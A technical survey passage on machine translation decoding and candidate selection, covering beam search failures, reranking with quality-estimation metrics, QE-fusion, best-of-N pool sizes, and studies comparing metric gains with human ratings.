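| Step | Best extensions and their probabilities | Width 1 keeps | Width 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | as (0.600), with (0.310), on (0.040) | as | as; with |
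| 2 | with "announcement" (0.279), as no (0.240), as a (0.210) | as no | with "announcement"; as no |
| 3 | with "announcement" + end token (0.265), as no surprise (0.228) | as no surprise | with "announcement" (finished, so the search stops) |

The wider beam finds a more probable translation, but it is the bad literal one. Greedy search discards "with" at the first step and finds the better translation by luck. Both searches discard "on" at the first step, so neither can produce "on cue".

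### A wide beam as the final decoder

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested beam widths on eight language pairs. As the beam widened, BLEU scores first rose and then, in almost all cases, fell. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech–English to about 30 for English–Romanian. Scores fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. Yang, Huang and Ma (2018) named this problem the "beam search curse" in *Breaking the Beam Search Curse*.

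To see what would happen if the search were perfect, Stahlberg and Byrne found the model's most probable translation of each of 2,169 English–German news sentences. Adding a token always lowers a translation's probability, so their program could abandon any partial translation that was already less probable than the best finished one. This method is slow but certain to find the most probable translation. In the table, a search error is a sentence for which a search method missed that translation.

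| Search | BLEU | Output length relative to reference | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the model gave an empty translation a higher probability than any other. Beam search gave good results only because it failed to find these empty translations. A beam width of 100 took ten times as long as a width of 10 and still made search errors on 53.6% of sentences.

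A translation's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so long translations can end up less probable than an empty one. A 40-token translation whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of about 0.013%. If the model gives the end token a probability of 0.02% at the first step, the empty translation is more probable. A narrow beam discards the empty translation at that step because many other first tokens have a probability above 0.02%. A wide beam can keep it until the probabilities of the longer translations fall below 0.02%. In Stahlberg and Byrne's test, the most probable translation was empty for almost all source sentences longer than 40 tokens.

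Banning empty outputs does not prevent overly short translations. When the researchers required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, many of the most probable ones were still only 30% to 50% as long as the source. A common remedy is length normalization, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens. In Koehn and Knowles's tests, it improved the best achievable quality for five of the eight language pairs. The best beam width was then between 30 and 50 in almost all cases, and quality still fell at larger widths. Yang and colleagues gained 0.9 BLEU points over length normalization by changing when the search stops.

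Stahlberg and Byrne also separated the effect of length from the other effects of searching harder. On the 48% of sentences for which the computation was feasible, they ran exact search but allowed only translations as long as the one beam search had found with a width of 10. Both methods scored 37.0 BLEU, so finding a more probable translation brought no measurable benefit once length was fixed.

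Beam search can also fail by copying the source sentence. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) found in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* that English–French beam search copied the source for 2.6% of sentences at width 1 and 3.5% at width 20. The first word of a copy has a low probability, so a wide beam is more likely to keep it. Once copying starts, the model gives each further copied word a high probability.

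These failures resemble metric exploitation because searching harder finds outputs that score higher than their quality warrants, though here the score is the model's probability instead of a metric. How bad the failures are depends on the model and the task. Stahlberg and Byrne's largest model gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences, half as many as the smaller model did. Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, found that the empty string was almost never the most probable output when similar models generated inflected forms of single words.

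### N-best lists as candidate pools

Beam search can return all k translations in its final beam instead of just the top-ranked one, and this n-best list can serve as a candidate pool for reranking. Every candidate had to stay among the k most probable at each step, which keeps out most of the unrelated sentences that ancestral sampling produces. But many candidates are near-copies of each other because they extend the same partial translation.

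If the metric scores of any two candidates on a beam list have a correlation of 0.9, the expected top score among 200 candidates is 0.87 standard deviations above the average, about the same as for three independent samples. This is because the part that the scores share cannot affect which candidate wins, and the remaining part has only about 0.32 times the standard deviation of the full score. The metric's errors probably vary less too, since they tend to be the same on near-copies. A beam list therefore limits both the possible improvement and the room for exploitation.

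In *Beam Search Strategies for Neural Machine Translation*, Freitag and Al-Onaizan (2017) added variety by limiting how many candidates could come from the same partial translation. A developer can also widen the beam, but that may add truncated translations and copies of the source to the pool. These candidates need low scores to be rejected, but some metrics, such as xCOMET, score them far too highly.

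### Beam lists and samples under human evaluation

Fernandes and colleagues compared beam search, ancestral sampling and nucleus sampling with p = 0.6 as sources of candidates. They used large English–German and English–Russian models that had won a WMT competition, and small English–German and English–French models trained on about 200,000 sentence pairs. The baseline was ordinary beam search with a width of 5, because wider beams gave similar or worse translations.

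They tested four ways of choosing from the pool:

- QE reranking used a single metric on 200 candidates.
- A tuned reranker added up the scores of four QE metrics and the model's log-probability. The researchers chose the weights that gave the best score on a reference-based metric, such as COMET, on separate validation data.
- MBR decoding used 50 candidates in the main comparison, because of its cost.
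- A two-stage method used the tuned reranker to shorten the list and MBR decoding to choose from what was left.

In English–German, scores generally rose with the number of candidates, especially with ancestral sampling, but selection from ancestral samples usually still did much worse than the baseline. One reason was label smoothing, a training technique that moves some probability from the correct token to all the others, so improbable tokens are sampled more often. Training a small model without it greatly improved selection from ancestral samples, but nucleus sampling and beam search with label smoothing were still better. With the large model, BLEU and ChrF fell as the pool grew, while COMET rose.

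Nucleus samples gave slightly better COMET scores with the large models, so the researchers used nucleus samples for the large models and beam lists for the small ones. Professional translators then rated 300 sentences per language pair from 1 to 5. Each cell gives the COMET score followed by the human rating, and higher is better for both.

| Output | English–German, large model, nucleus | English–Russian, large model, nucleus | English–German, small model, beam | English–French, small model, beam |
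|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.580 / 4.28 | 0.536 / 3.62 | 0.303 / 3.68 | 0.481 / 3.92 |
| QE reranking with COMET-QE | 0.601 / 4.19 | 0.621 / 3.25 | 0.407 / 3.67 | 0.555 / 3.63 |
| Tuned reranker | 0.628 / **4.33** | 0.644 / 3.65 | 0.472 / **3.90** | 0.639 / 4.05 |
| MBR with COMET | 0.636 / 4.27 | 0.624 / 3.66 | 0.448 / 3.79 | 0.613 / 4.05 |
| Two-stage | 0.642 / 4.30 | 0.674 / **3.72** | 0.501 / 3.83 | 0.661 / **4.09** |

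(Bold marks the highest human rating in each column.)

COMET scored QE reranking above the baseline in all four tests, but human raters never did. BLEU matched the raters better here, since QE reranking had both the lowest BLEU score and the lowest human rating in every test. But BLEU also scored the tuned reranker below the baseline with both large models, where raters slightly preferred the reranker, so a drop in BLEU is only a reason to check the output.

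The English–French result also shows that a beam list does not prevent exploitation. QE reranking lowered the rating by 0.29 points, nearly as much as the 0.37 points in English–Russian, where the pool came from nucleus sampling. A list of 200 beam candidates from a small model may contain many bad translations. The study doesn't show which kind of pool is safer, because the raters never saw beam lists and nucleus samples from the same model.

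The tuned reranker was rated above the baseline in all four tests, but only the small-model improvements were statistically significant. Combining metrics may help because a bad candidate then has to score well on several at once. Including the model's log-probability may also lower the scores of strange candidates. The researchers did not test these two components separately, and they also optimized the weights, so the cause of the improvement is uncertain.

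A separate MQM evaluation of the large models gave similar results. In English–German, the beam search baseline had 139 major errors, QE reranking 204, MBR decoding 161 and the tuned reranker 109. MBR decoding had a higher COMET score than the tuned reranker but more major errors than the baseline. It used COMET to choose each translation, whereas the tuned reranker used COMET only to set its weights. In English–Russian, both the tuned reranker and the two-stage method were significantly better than the baseline and roughly halved the number of wrongly chosen words.

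### Recombining candidates with QE-fusion

Reranking can only output a translation that is already in the pool. If one candidate gets the preposition right and another gets the verb right, it has to give up one of them. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis (2024), in *Don't Rank, Combine!*, propose QE-fusion, which builds a new translation from parts of several candidates:

1. A QE metric scores every candidate, and the highest-scoring one becomes the base.
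2. An edit-distance program compares the base with the other candidates and lists the places where they differ, along with the alternative wordings for each place.
3. At the first of these places, the algorithm substitutes each alternative in turn and scores every resulting translation with the metric.
4. It keeps the b best translations, including the unchanged base if it scores well enough, and moves on to the next place.
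5. After the last place, it outputs the translation with the highest score.

Five candidates that differ in ten places, with three wordings at each place, allow 3¹⁰ or 59,049 combinations. The algorithm scores only a small fraction of these. Since it starts from the winner of QE reranking and replaces it only with a higher-scoring translation, its output never scores lower than that winner on the selection metric.

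Recombination makes it easier to combine wordings that the metric scores highly, whether they are good or overrated. Suppose the metric favors one wording at each of four places, and each of these wordings appears independently in a fifth of the candidates. A single candidate has a 0.16% chance of containing all four, so a pool of 5 includes such a candidate 0.8% of the time. But all four wordings appear somewhere in the pool 20% of the time, and QE-fusion can then combine them. Without recombination, the pool would need about 143 candidates to have the same chance of including one with all four.

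Vernikos and Popescu-Belis tested QE-fusion, which uses CometKiwi to build translations from pools of 5 candidates, with six language models and two versions of NLLB, a multilingual translation model. QE-fusion scored higher than QE reranking on BLEURT in every setting, by 0.4 to 1.8 points with the language models and 0.2 to 0.8 points with NLLB. They attribute the smaller gains with NLLB to its less varied candidates, which give QE-fusion fewer differences to use.

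QE-fusion scored higher on BLEURT than both QE reranking and MBR decoding at every pool size tested, from 5 to 200, for English–German translation with XGLM-2.9B, a small multilingual language model. For pools of up to 25, it matched an "oracle" that used COMET and the human reference to pick the best candidate. However, the oracle chose by COMET and the comparison used BLEURT, so QE-fusion may not have reached the best BLEURT score available in the pool.

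More than half of the translations that QE-fusion built from 5 candidates did not appear among 200 samples from the same model. QE-fusion returned an unchanged candidate less than 40% of the time with a pool of 5 and about 20% with a pool of 200. Its running time grew in proportion to the pool size and was about five times that of QE reranking.

The checks for metric exploitation were limited. Vernikos and Popescu-Belis acknowledge that CometKiwi and COMET are closely related, and they cite BLEURT, BLEU and ChrF as evidence that the improvement is real. BLEURT is the most favourable of these, but it was also trained on WMT ratings. Their claim that QE-fusion consistently beats reranking on all three is too strong. With Tower-7B, a language model tuned for translation and one of the best they tested, QE-fusion had slightly lower BLEU scores than QE reranking for English–German (29.64 against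 29.77) and German–French (31.97 against 32.45).

They also counted translations with almost no overlap with the reference, as a sign of hallucination. For Chinese–English with Llama2-7B, a general language model, the share of these translations fell from 3.6% with QE reranking to 3.1% with QE-fusion, and QE-fusion had the lowest share in nine of ten settings. This measure catches completely wrong translations but would miss the errors that recombination seems most likely to introduce, such as a pronoun from one candidate that no longer agrees with a noun from another. Human evaluation was still under way when they wrote the paper.

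### Consulting a score during generation

Other methods use a score while the translation is still being written. A normal metric can't do this well because it expects a complete translation. One solution is a value network, a neural network trained to predict from a partial translation how good the finished one will be. He, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Decoding with Value Networks for Neural Machine Translation*, took the idea from the Go program AlphaGo and used it to guide beam search. A simple version ranks each partial translation h by a weighted sum:

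$$\text{score}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{\log P(h \mid x)}{|h|} + \alpha\, v(x, h)$$

Here |h| is the number of tokens so far, v is the metric score predicted by the value network, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. With α = 0, this is beam search with length normalization. A higher α gives more weight to the predicted metric score and less to the model's probability, which keeps the translation close to what the model would normally write.

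In *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021) compared this method with sampling and reranking and with Monte Carlo tree search. Tree search repeatedly explores possible continuations, estimates how well each will turn out, and spends more computation on the promising ones before choosing the next token. The researchers found that the best method depended heavily on which metric they were trying to maximize.

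Their reference-free metric was a multilingual version of BERTScore, which compares word representations and isn't trained on human ratings. Fernandes and colleagues point out that its agreement with human judgement is unclear. The results therefore don't show how a search guided by COMET or MetricX would behave. A value network also adds its own errors to those of the metric it approximates, and the search can exploit both.

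### Why pool size no longer measures selection strength

In best-of-N, selection can make an output at most N times as probable as it was before selection. A method that selects at every token can exceed this limit because the effect multiplies across tokens. Suppose a system samples 4 possible next tokens, keeps the one with the highest predicted value, and repeats this for 20 tokens. It makes 80 value predictions and writes only one complete translation, but it can make that translation up to 4²⁰ (about a trillion) times as probable.

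The divergence formula for best-of-N gives a fairer comparison. Choosing the best of 4 samples gives a divergence of at most log 4 − 3/4, or 0.64, so 20 such choices give at most 12.7. Best-of-N with 80 complete samples gives at most 3.4, and would need about 900,000 samples to reach 12.7 under the formula. The actual divergence of the token-by-token method will usually be much lower, because a translation model is often nearly certain of the next token and all 4 samples are then the same. Still, two systems that make the same number of metric or value predictions can differ greatly in how far they move from the original model.

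QE-fusion can join two phrases that the sampling rule would never have allowed together, for instance because the second begins with a token outside the nucleus in its new context. The sampling distribution gives the result a probability of zero, so the divergence from that distribution is infinite, even with a pool of 5. Gui and colleagues show that a defect in the metric's top-scoring fraction δ can do only limited damage when Nδ is small, but their guarantee covers only outputs drawn from the sampling distribution, so it does not apply here.

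## Metric gains against human judgement as the pool grows

As the pool grows, the metric score of the selected translation keeps rising, but its actual quality may rise more slowly, stop rising, or fall. Comparing one small pool with one large one can't distinguish these outcomes, because quality may have peaked in between. Finding a peak requires human ratings at three or more pool sizes, but the broadest study of pool size in translation has them at only two.

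### Best-of-N with up to 1,024 candidates

In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) translated the WMT24 test set with five general-purpose language models from the Qwen2.5 family, ranging from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, without any extra training. For each source text, they drew 1,024 candidates by nucleus sampling (p = 0.95, temperature 1) and selected one with CometKiwi-22. To measure smaller pools, they drew random subsets of 1 to 512 of these candidates, in powers of two, and repeated this five times.

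The tests covered six well-resourced language pairs: English into Chinese, Japanese, German, Spanish and Russian, and Japanese into Chinese. Averaged over these pairs, scores on four other learned metrics were still rising at 1,024 candidates. BLEU and ChrF++ rose until about 16 to 32 candidates and then declined slightly. The table shows the English–Chinese results for the smallest and largest models. Remedy is a learned metric trained on human preferences.

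| Model and pool size | BLEU | ChrF++ | Remedy | MetricX (lower is better) | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, 1 candidate | 30.4 | 26.3 | 62.55 | 3.50 | 70.94 |
| 3B, 8 candidates | 31.7 | 27.2 | 65.25 | 2.84 | 74.72 |
| 3B, 1,024 candidates | 31.7 | 27.4 | 65.82 | 2.58 | 77.70 |
| 72B, 1 candidate | 40.6 | 34.0 | 67.33 | 2.53 | 77.33 |
| 72B, 8 candidates | 40.9 | 34.5 | 67.96 | 2.27 | 79.46 |
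| 72B, 1,024 candidates | 40.6 | 34.5 | 68.04 | 2.14 | 80.90 |

All the learned metrics improve as the pool grows, but they differ in how much the largest pools add. In the normal model, about 56% of the gain from 1,024 candidates should come after the eighth candidate, both for true quality and for every metric that correlates with the selection metric. In the table, the share is 40% to 44% on xCOMET, which belongs to the same family as CometKiwi, 28% to 33% on MetricX, and 11% to 17% on Remedy. The share is therefore highest on the related metric. Metric exploitation would produce this pattern, but so would a metric whose scores bunch together for good translations.

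Four bilingual annotators then rated English–Japanese translations with ESA. They rated 50 segments for each model size, at pool sizes of 1 and 1,024 only.

| Model | ESA score, 1 candidate | ESA score, 1,024 candidates | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.71 | 62.24 | 16.5 |
| 7B | 44.66 | 67.42 | 22.8 |
| 14B | 60.22 | 69.84 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 67.14 | 73.02 | 5.9 |
| 72B | 69.42 | 74.58 | 5.2 |
| Human reference | 73.49 | | |

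All five models improved, and the weaker models improved most. This is good evidence that selecting from a very large pool can help even when the selection uses only one metric. The results also show that BLEU and ChrF++ can miss real improvements, since a small model with many candidates often overtook a larger model with one in the human ratings, but never on those two metrics.

Tan and colleagues overstate their results when they say that small models with 1,024 candidates "consistently outperform" larger models with one. The small models scored higher in seven of the ten possible comparisons, and by less than half a point in two of those seven. With only 50 segments, such small differences are weak evidence. If the difference between two outputs for the same segment had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference over 50 segments would have a margin of error of about 5.5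 points. The gains of the three smaller models would be well outside that margin, but the 72B model's gain would not.

The ratings also can't show where quality levelled off, or whether it peaked. The 3B model's score might have climbed steadily from 46 to 62, reached 62 with 32 candidates and stayed there, or risen to 68 and then fallen back to 62. The slight decline in BLEU after 32 candidates doesn't settle which of these happened, since BLEU underestimated the overall gain.

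The starting point, a pool of one, is a random sample at temperature 1. Such a sample is usually worse than the same model's greedy translation, which is made by always picking the most probable token. The Korean–Italian experiment with pivot translation showed this difference. Greedy search could therefore have produced some of the gain in the ESA ratings without a metric or a pool, but the study did not have annotators rate greedy translations.

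The same caution applies to a comparison by Wu and colleagues, in which the first translation from Qwen3-32B was again a sample at temperature 1. Annotators compared it with a translation selected from 30 successive attempts. They preferred the selected translation for accuracy, fluency and style, by a wider margin than they preferred an unselected second attempt to the first.

Selection also reduced BLEU less than training on a similar metric did. Tan and colleagues reproduced a method that uses reinforcement learning to raise a 7B model's CometKiwi-XL score. In English–Chinese, the trained model scored 27.8 BLEU, compared with 35.2 for the untrained model and 35.4 for best-of-1,024. The selected translations also scored higher than the trained model's on xCOMET (79.12 against 78.01). This is consistent with the limit on how far best-of-N can change the output, because it can only choose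 among translations the original model produces.

### Selecting the wrong language

The results were very different for English–Icelandic, the only low-resource pair in the study. Scores on the learned metrics again rose steadily with pool size, but ChrF++ fell substantially for every model except the largest. The smaller models often mixed other languages into their Icelandic, and the learned metrics did not penalize this enough.

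Tan and colleagues show what happened to one sentence about independent oversight of jails:

| Pool size | CometKiwi score | Selected output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.298 | Garbled Icelandic |
| 4 | 0.311 | Garbled Icelandic |
| 16 | 0.357 | Garbled Icelandic with an English phrase |
| 64 | 0.361 | Garbled Icelandic with words from other languages |
| 256 | 0.414 | Garbled Icelandic with a long passage in Chinese |
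| 1,024 | 0.804 | Almost entirely Chinese |

The final output is a fairly accurate Chinese translation of the English sentence. Neither the source nor the candidate given to CometKiwi specifies the target language. The high score may therefore be accurate as a measure of meaning, but the output is useless to someone who reads only Icelandic.

This looks like the rare-error case described earlier. If one sample in a thousand were a complete Chinese translation, 23% of pools of 256 would contain at least one, compared with 64% of pools of 1,024. The study does not report how often such samples occurred.

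It is harder to say how much quality fell. The smallest pool's output was already garbled, so quality could not fall much for this sentence. ChrF++ still drops when Chinese replaces garbled Icelandic, because the garbled text shares some character sequences with an Icelandic reference and the Chinese text shares almost none. Quality does fall wherever a smaller pool would have yielded an understandable Icelandic translation, but nobody rated the Icelandic outputs, so the number of such sentences is unknown.

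The independent metrics did not reveal the problem, even though they compared the outputs with Icelandic references. A developer who relied on any of them would have concluded that larger pools helped in Icelandic as they did in Japanese. Checking the language of each candidate before scoring would catch the fully Chinese output but might miss a sentence with one foreign phrase.

### Wrong numbers and names

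Other errors are much harder to notice. In *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used selection to find errors that COMET does not detect. They trained German–English and English–German models on about 5.6 million sentence pairs and drew 100 ancestral samples for each of about 1,000 test sentences per direction. They used the same samples as candidates and pseudo-references, and compared MBR decoding using COMET with MBR decoding using BLEU and ChrF++.

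In one German source sentence, a musician named Green left a band in 1970. MBR decoding with ChrF++ selected a translation with the correct year, but MBR decoding with COMET selected one with 1980. The researchers found several such cases in which most of the samples contained the right number.

To count these errors, they compared the numbers in each output with those in the source and checked every mismatch by hand. They also used a program to compare people's names with those in a human reference. The first column covers both directions, and the other two cover English–German.

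| Output | Genuine number errors | Number match (F1) | Name match (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | – | 95.73 | 70.03 |
| MBR with BLEU | 4.4% | 91.37 | 62.50 |
| MBR with ChrF++ | 4.6% | 93.43 | 62.44 |
| MBR with COMET (2020 version) | 7.2% | 89.14 | 54.17 |
| MBR with COMET (2021 version) | 16.6% | 77.10 | 53.31 |

F1 combines the share of expected numbers or names that appear in the output with the share of those in the output that are expected, and a perfect match scores 100. Correct translations can also lose points, for example when "3 pm" becomes "15:00", and the human references scored only 93.46 on numbers.

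The 2021 version of COMET did worse than the 2020 version, although its developers trained it on the more detailed MQM ratings. Beam search had the best number match, so the sampled pool introduced errors that COMET did not remove.

Amrhein and Sennrich then measured how much COMET penalizes a wrong number. They made small changes to a human translation and recorded the fall in its average score against the 100 samples. For English–German, replacing one digit lowered the score by 0.011, while replacing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.180. Two correct human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so an ordinary difference in wording could easily outweigh a wrong digit.

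Poor pseudo-references only partly explained the small penalty for changed digits. When the researchers made the same changes to beam search output and scored it against two human references, the penalty for a changed digit was still only 0.019, compared with 0.295 for a changed letter in a noun.

The study used 100 samples throughout, so it does not show how pool size affects these errors. In theory, a larger pool need not make them more common. Suppose that 5% of the samples contain a wrong number and that these errors do not affect the metric's scores. If these samples are otherwise as good as the rest, every candidate has the same chance of being selected, and 5% of the selected translations contain a wrong number whatever the pool size. If a wrong number instead lowers a translation's score by a tenth of a standard deviation, and scores are normally distributed, the share falls below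 4% with 1,024 candidates.

When a metric does not penalise an error, such as a wrong number, selection keeps the error rate of the sampled pool. That rate is higher than with beam search, but it does not grow with N. When a metric rewards an error, the error becomes more common as the pool grows. This happened with the Chinese outputs, which CometKiwi scored above everything else.

Amrhein and Sennrich also tried to repair COMET. They added about 61,000 artificial examples with altered numbers and names to the 640,000 original training examples, and lowered the human score attached to each altered translation. With the largest reduction, the number match for MBR decoding in English–German rose from 89.14 to 90.17, and the name match rose from 54.17 to 60.48. In every test, however, the repaired metric still did worse than at least one of the two overlap metrics. The researchers suspect that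 the pretrained language model inside COMET represents different numbers in nearly the same way, which later training may not be able to undo.

Artificial examples of omissions and unrelated sentences worked better for MetricX-24, but these errors are much larger than a changed digit. The COMET results come from two early versions of the metric and two translation directions, so they don't give an error rate for current metrics.

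### How far 128 candidates misled the metrics

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) measured the gap between metric scores and human ratings at a fixed pool size. They used epsilon sampling to draw 128 candidates for each sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model. Across 14 language pairs, they selected outputs with each of many metrics and scored those outputs with all the other metrics.

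For six of the pairs (English into German, Hindi, Malayalam, Hausa and Swahili, and Chinese into English), raters annotated 400 segments each with MQM. One rater scored every output for a given segment, so differences in strictness between raters do not affect the comparison, but each score depends on one person's judgement.

The baseline here was greedy search, which is a stronger starting point than a random sample. The table gives the main results. MetricX-QE is the version of MetricX that does not use a reference translation.

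| Measure | Greedy search | MBR with MetricX | QE reranking with MetricX-QE | Ensemble of metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 1.09 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 | 84.4 | 85.2 |
| CometKiwi-23-XXL | 76.8 | 79.0 | 78.3 | 79.5 |
| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 84.4 | 86.4 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 76.6 | 75.6 | 79.2 |
| ChrF | 57.2 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 57.4 |
| Human MQM error score (lower is better) | 1.52 | 1.59 | 1.77 | 1.27 |

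MetricX predicts an MQM error score, so its predictions can be compared with the human ratings, but only roughly, because the automatic scores cover all 14 pairs and the ratings cover only six. For greedy translations, the average MetricX score was 1.58 and the average human score was 1.52. For translations selected with MetricX, the averages were 0.66 and 1.59. MetricX was therefore accurate on average for greedy translations, but it predicted less than half the human error score for translations it was used to select.

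xCOMET and CometKiwi scores also rose, although neither metric was used to select the translations. Both scores also rose when MetricX-QE was the selection metric, even though raters found the translations significantly worse than greedy output. xCOMET and CometKiwi come from a different developer than MetricX, so evaluating with another team's metric did not solve the problem.

COMET-22, BLEURT and ChrF scores fell slightly or sharply for both of these methods, which agrees better with the raters' judgements. But ChrF can also fall when translation quality does not, as the English–Japanese ratings showed. xCOMET also failed to distinguish good selection from poor selection. It scored the ensemble slightly lower than MBR decoding with MetricX, although the raters found far fewer errors in the ensemble's translations.

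Results varied by language pair. In English–German, MBR decoding with COMET-22 lowered the error score from 2.22 for greedy search to 2.07, but MBR decoding with xCOMET-XXL raised it to 2.74 and QE reranking with CometKiwi-23-XXL raised it to 2.96. In Chinese–English, all five single-metric methods did worse than greedy search, and MBR decoding with MetricX raised the error score from 2.56 to 3.15.

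Averaged over the six pairs, MetricX selection reduced the score for errors of style, terminology and local conventions from 0.43 to 0.30. Fluency was almost unchanged, but the score for accuracy errors rose from 0.80 to 0.98. One Chinese sentence said that a seller had not yet shipped an item but could do so in the afternoon. MBR decoding with either MetricX or xCOMET-XXL selected a translation saying that the seller did not have the item in stock. The rater gave this translation 10 points of accuracy errors, but its MetricX score was better than that of the correct greedy translation (0.259 against 0.659).

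These findings conflict with earlier human evaluations, including the epsilon sampling study, in which MBR decoding with BLEURT clearly beat beam search. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that the results differ because translation models have changed. Older models produced awkward text, so selecting with a metric that rewards fluency could improve it a lot. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent and had a lower error score than the human references in five of the six pairs. Selection therefore had less to improve but could still introduce accuracy errors.

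This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The raters did not see translations selected with BLEURT, the metric used in the earlier studies, so the choice of metric could explain some of the conflict. Kovacs and colleagues also checked whether unfamiliar kinds of text were the cause. They compared news, product reviews, social media posts, speech transcripts and manuals, and found no clear pattern.

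The ensemble worked much better than any single metric that the raters assessed in all six pairs. It ranked the 128 candidates separately by each metric and selected the one with the best average rank. It included MetricX, COMET-22, BLEURT and overlap metrics, but not xCOMET or CometKiwi. In the example about the seller, COMET-22 gave the false translation a lower score than the greedy one, and the ensemble chose an accurate translation.

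Adding a closely related metric did not have this effect. When the researchers used MetricX-QE to narrow the pool to 32 candidates and MetricX to choose among them, the error score was 1.53, almost the same as for greedy search.

### Which segments carry the overstatement

A system's average score may not show where the gap arises. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* looked at individual segments, using MBR decoding with COMET to select from pools of 20 English–Chinese translations generated by Tower-v2-7B. On average, selection raised COMET from 87.22 to 88.38 and lowered ChrF from 43.23 to 39.75.

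A good paraphrase can also lower ChrF, so the researchers needed an example of an improvement made without using COMET. They used greedy output from the 70-billion-parameter version of Tower-v2, which is better than that from the 7-billion-parameter version. COMET and ChrF moved in the same direction between the two outputs for more than 70% of segments.

With COMET selection, COMET and ChrF agreed for about 63% of segments. In roughly 33%, COMET rose while ChrF fell. Where ChrF did not change, COMET rose by almost 2 points on average. According to earlier work that the paper cites, when two ordinary systems differ by that much, people normally prefer the higher-scoring one about 95% of the time. After selection, however, a difference that large could appear with no improvement in ChrF.

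Selecting with BLEURT similarly distorted COMET scores, though less strongly. Segment-level BLEURT and COMET scores correlated at 0.75, so a translation with an inflated BLEURT score will often have an inflated COMET score too. The researchers repeated the experiment with 50 candidates and the larger model and reached similar conclusions.

The researchers also checked the distortion against human scores from WMT24. They compared Tower-v2-70B, which had entered the competition with MBR decoding based on COMET, and GPT-4, which had not used the metric, with four other systems, segment by segment. For a given difference in human score, Tower-v2-70B had a larger COMET advantage over the other systems than GPT-4 did. The large score gains were therefore partly due to selection, and they occurred in a minority of segments that was large enough to change the average.

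To correct the scores, the researchers developed MintAdjust. It learns to predict a translation's COMET score from its scores on other metrics, using only translations that COMET did not help to select. For a selected translation, the predicted score then replaces the actual one. They tested the method on WMT24 system pairs that included the Tower system, with a measure of how closely a metric's confidence in each ranking matches that of the raters:

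| Evaluation method | All pairs with the Tower system | Pairs with other strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET (the selection metric) | 0.828 | 0.678 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| xCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 |

MintAdjust improved on COMET only slightly among the strong systems and hardly at all overall. MetricX and xCOMET did no better than COMET, even though COMET had selected the translations, so replacing it with either one would not have made the evaluation of this system more reliable.

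### Reranked systems in the WMT rankings

The WMT competitions provide another check on systems that use large pools, because they rank systems first by automatic metrics and then by human ratings. In 2024, the Tower system ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not in all of them by human ratings.

A 2025 entry shows the same gap with a much larger pool. *Simple Test Time Scaling for Machine Translation* (Tan and Monz, 2025) describes Kaze-MT, which sampled 512 Japanese–Chinese candidates per paragraph from Qwen2.5-72B and selected one by average rank on CometKiwi-22, MetricX-24 and Remedy. It came fourth of 41 systems in the automatic ranking. Among the 18 systems that human raters assessed, it had the ninth-best average score, and the organizers gave it an official rank of 8 to 13 to account for statistical uncertainty.

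Three of the five metrics in the automatic ranking belong to the same families as Kaze-MT's selection metrics. Kaze-MT came third on one of these, xCOMET-XL. When GPT-4.1 scored the translations using a GEMBA prompt, Kaze-MT came seventh, which is closer to the human result. Claude-4, a general-purpose language model, had a worse automatic rank than Kaze-MT, but human raters scored it significantly better.

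Tan and Monz give two possible reasons for the gap, the related metrics and general disagreement between metrics and people. The second reason matters because a system called In2x fell even further, from second place to a human rank between 10 and 13. Kaze-MT combined three metrics, much like the successful ensemble of Kovacs and colleagues, but all three were learned metrics that use no reference and may share more errors.

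The competition does not show whether selection helped or harmed Kaze-MT. Raters did not score the same Qwen model's output without selection, so selection could have improved the translations considerably while raising their metric scores even more. A lower rank from human raters than from automatic metrics is evidence that the metrics overstated the system's quality relative to other systems, but not that a smaller pool would have been better.

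### Slower gains, plateaus and declines

The ensemble experiment provides the clearest evidence that quality can improve more slowly than the metric score. Compared with greedy search, the ensemble reduced the human error score by 16%, about half the 31% reduction in the MetricX error score. The exact ratio is uncertain because MetricX was one of the selection metrics and the two averages cover different sets of languages.

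There is less evidence that quality stops rising at some pool size. Between 8 and 1,024 candidates, Remedy scores for the 72B model's English–Chinese translations rose by only 0.08 and BLEU fell back to its starting value, but xCOMET rose by another 1.44 points. Without human ratings between the two extremes, it is unclear which metric followed quality most closely.

Raters have several times judged selected translations worse than beam or greedy output, both with MetricX-QE and in the 2022 tests of QE reranking. This shows that selection can do harm, but not that quality falls as the pool grows. Quality might start low with a single random sample, rise with every added candidate, and still be below greedy search with 128 candidates. In the 2023 study, epsilon sampling at a higher temperature also led to worse translations with better BLEURT scores, but the higher- and lower-temperature pools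 both had 1,024 candidates.

Only the Icelandic results show quality declining as the pool grows, and they are based on ChrF++ and one worked example. They make a real decline likely for language pairs that the translation model translates poorly. For well-resourced languages, the human ratings neither show a decline nor rule one out.

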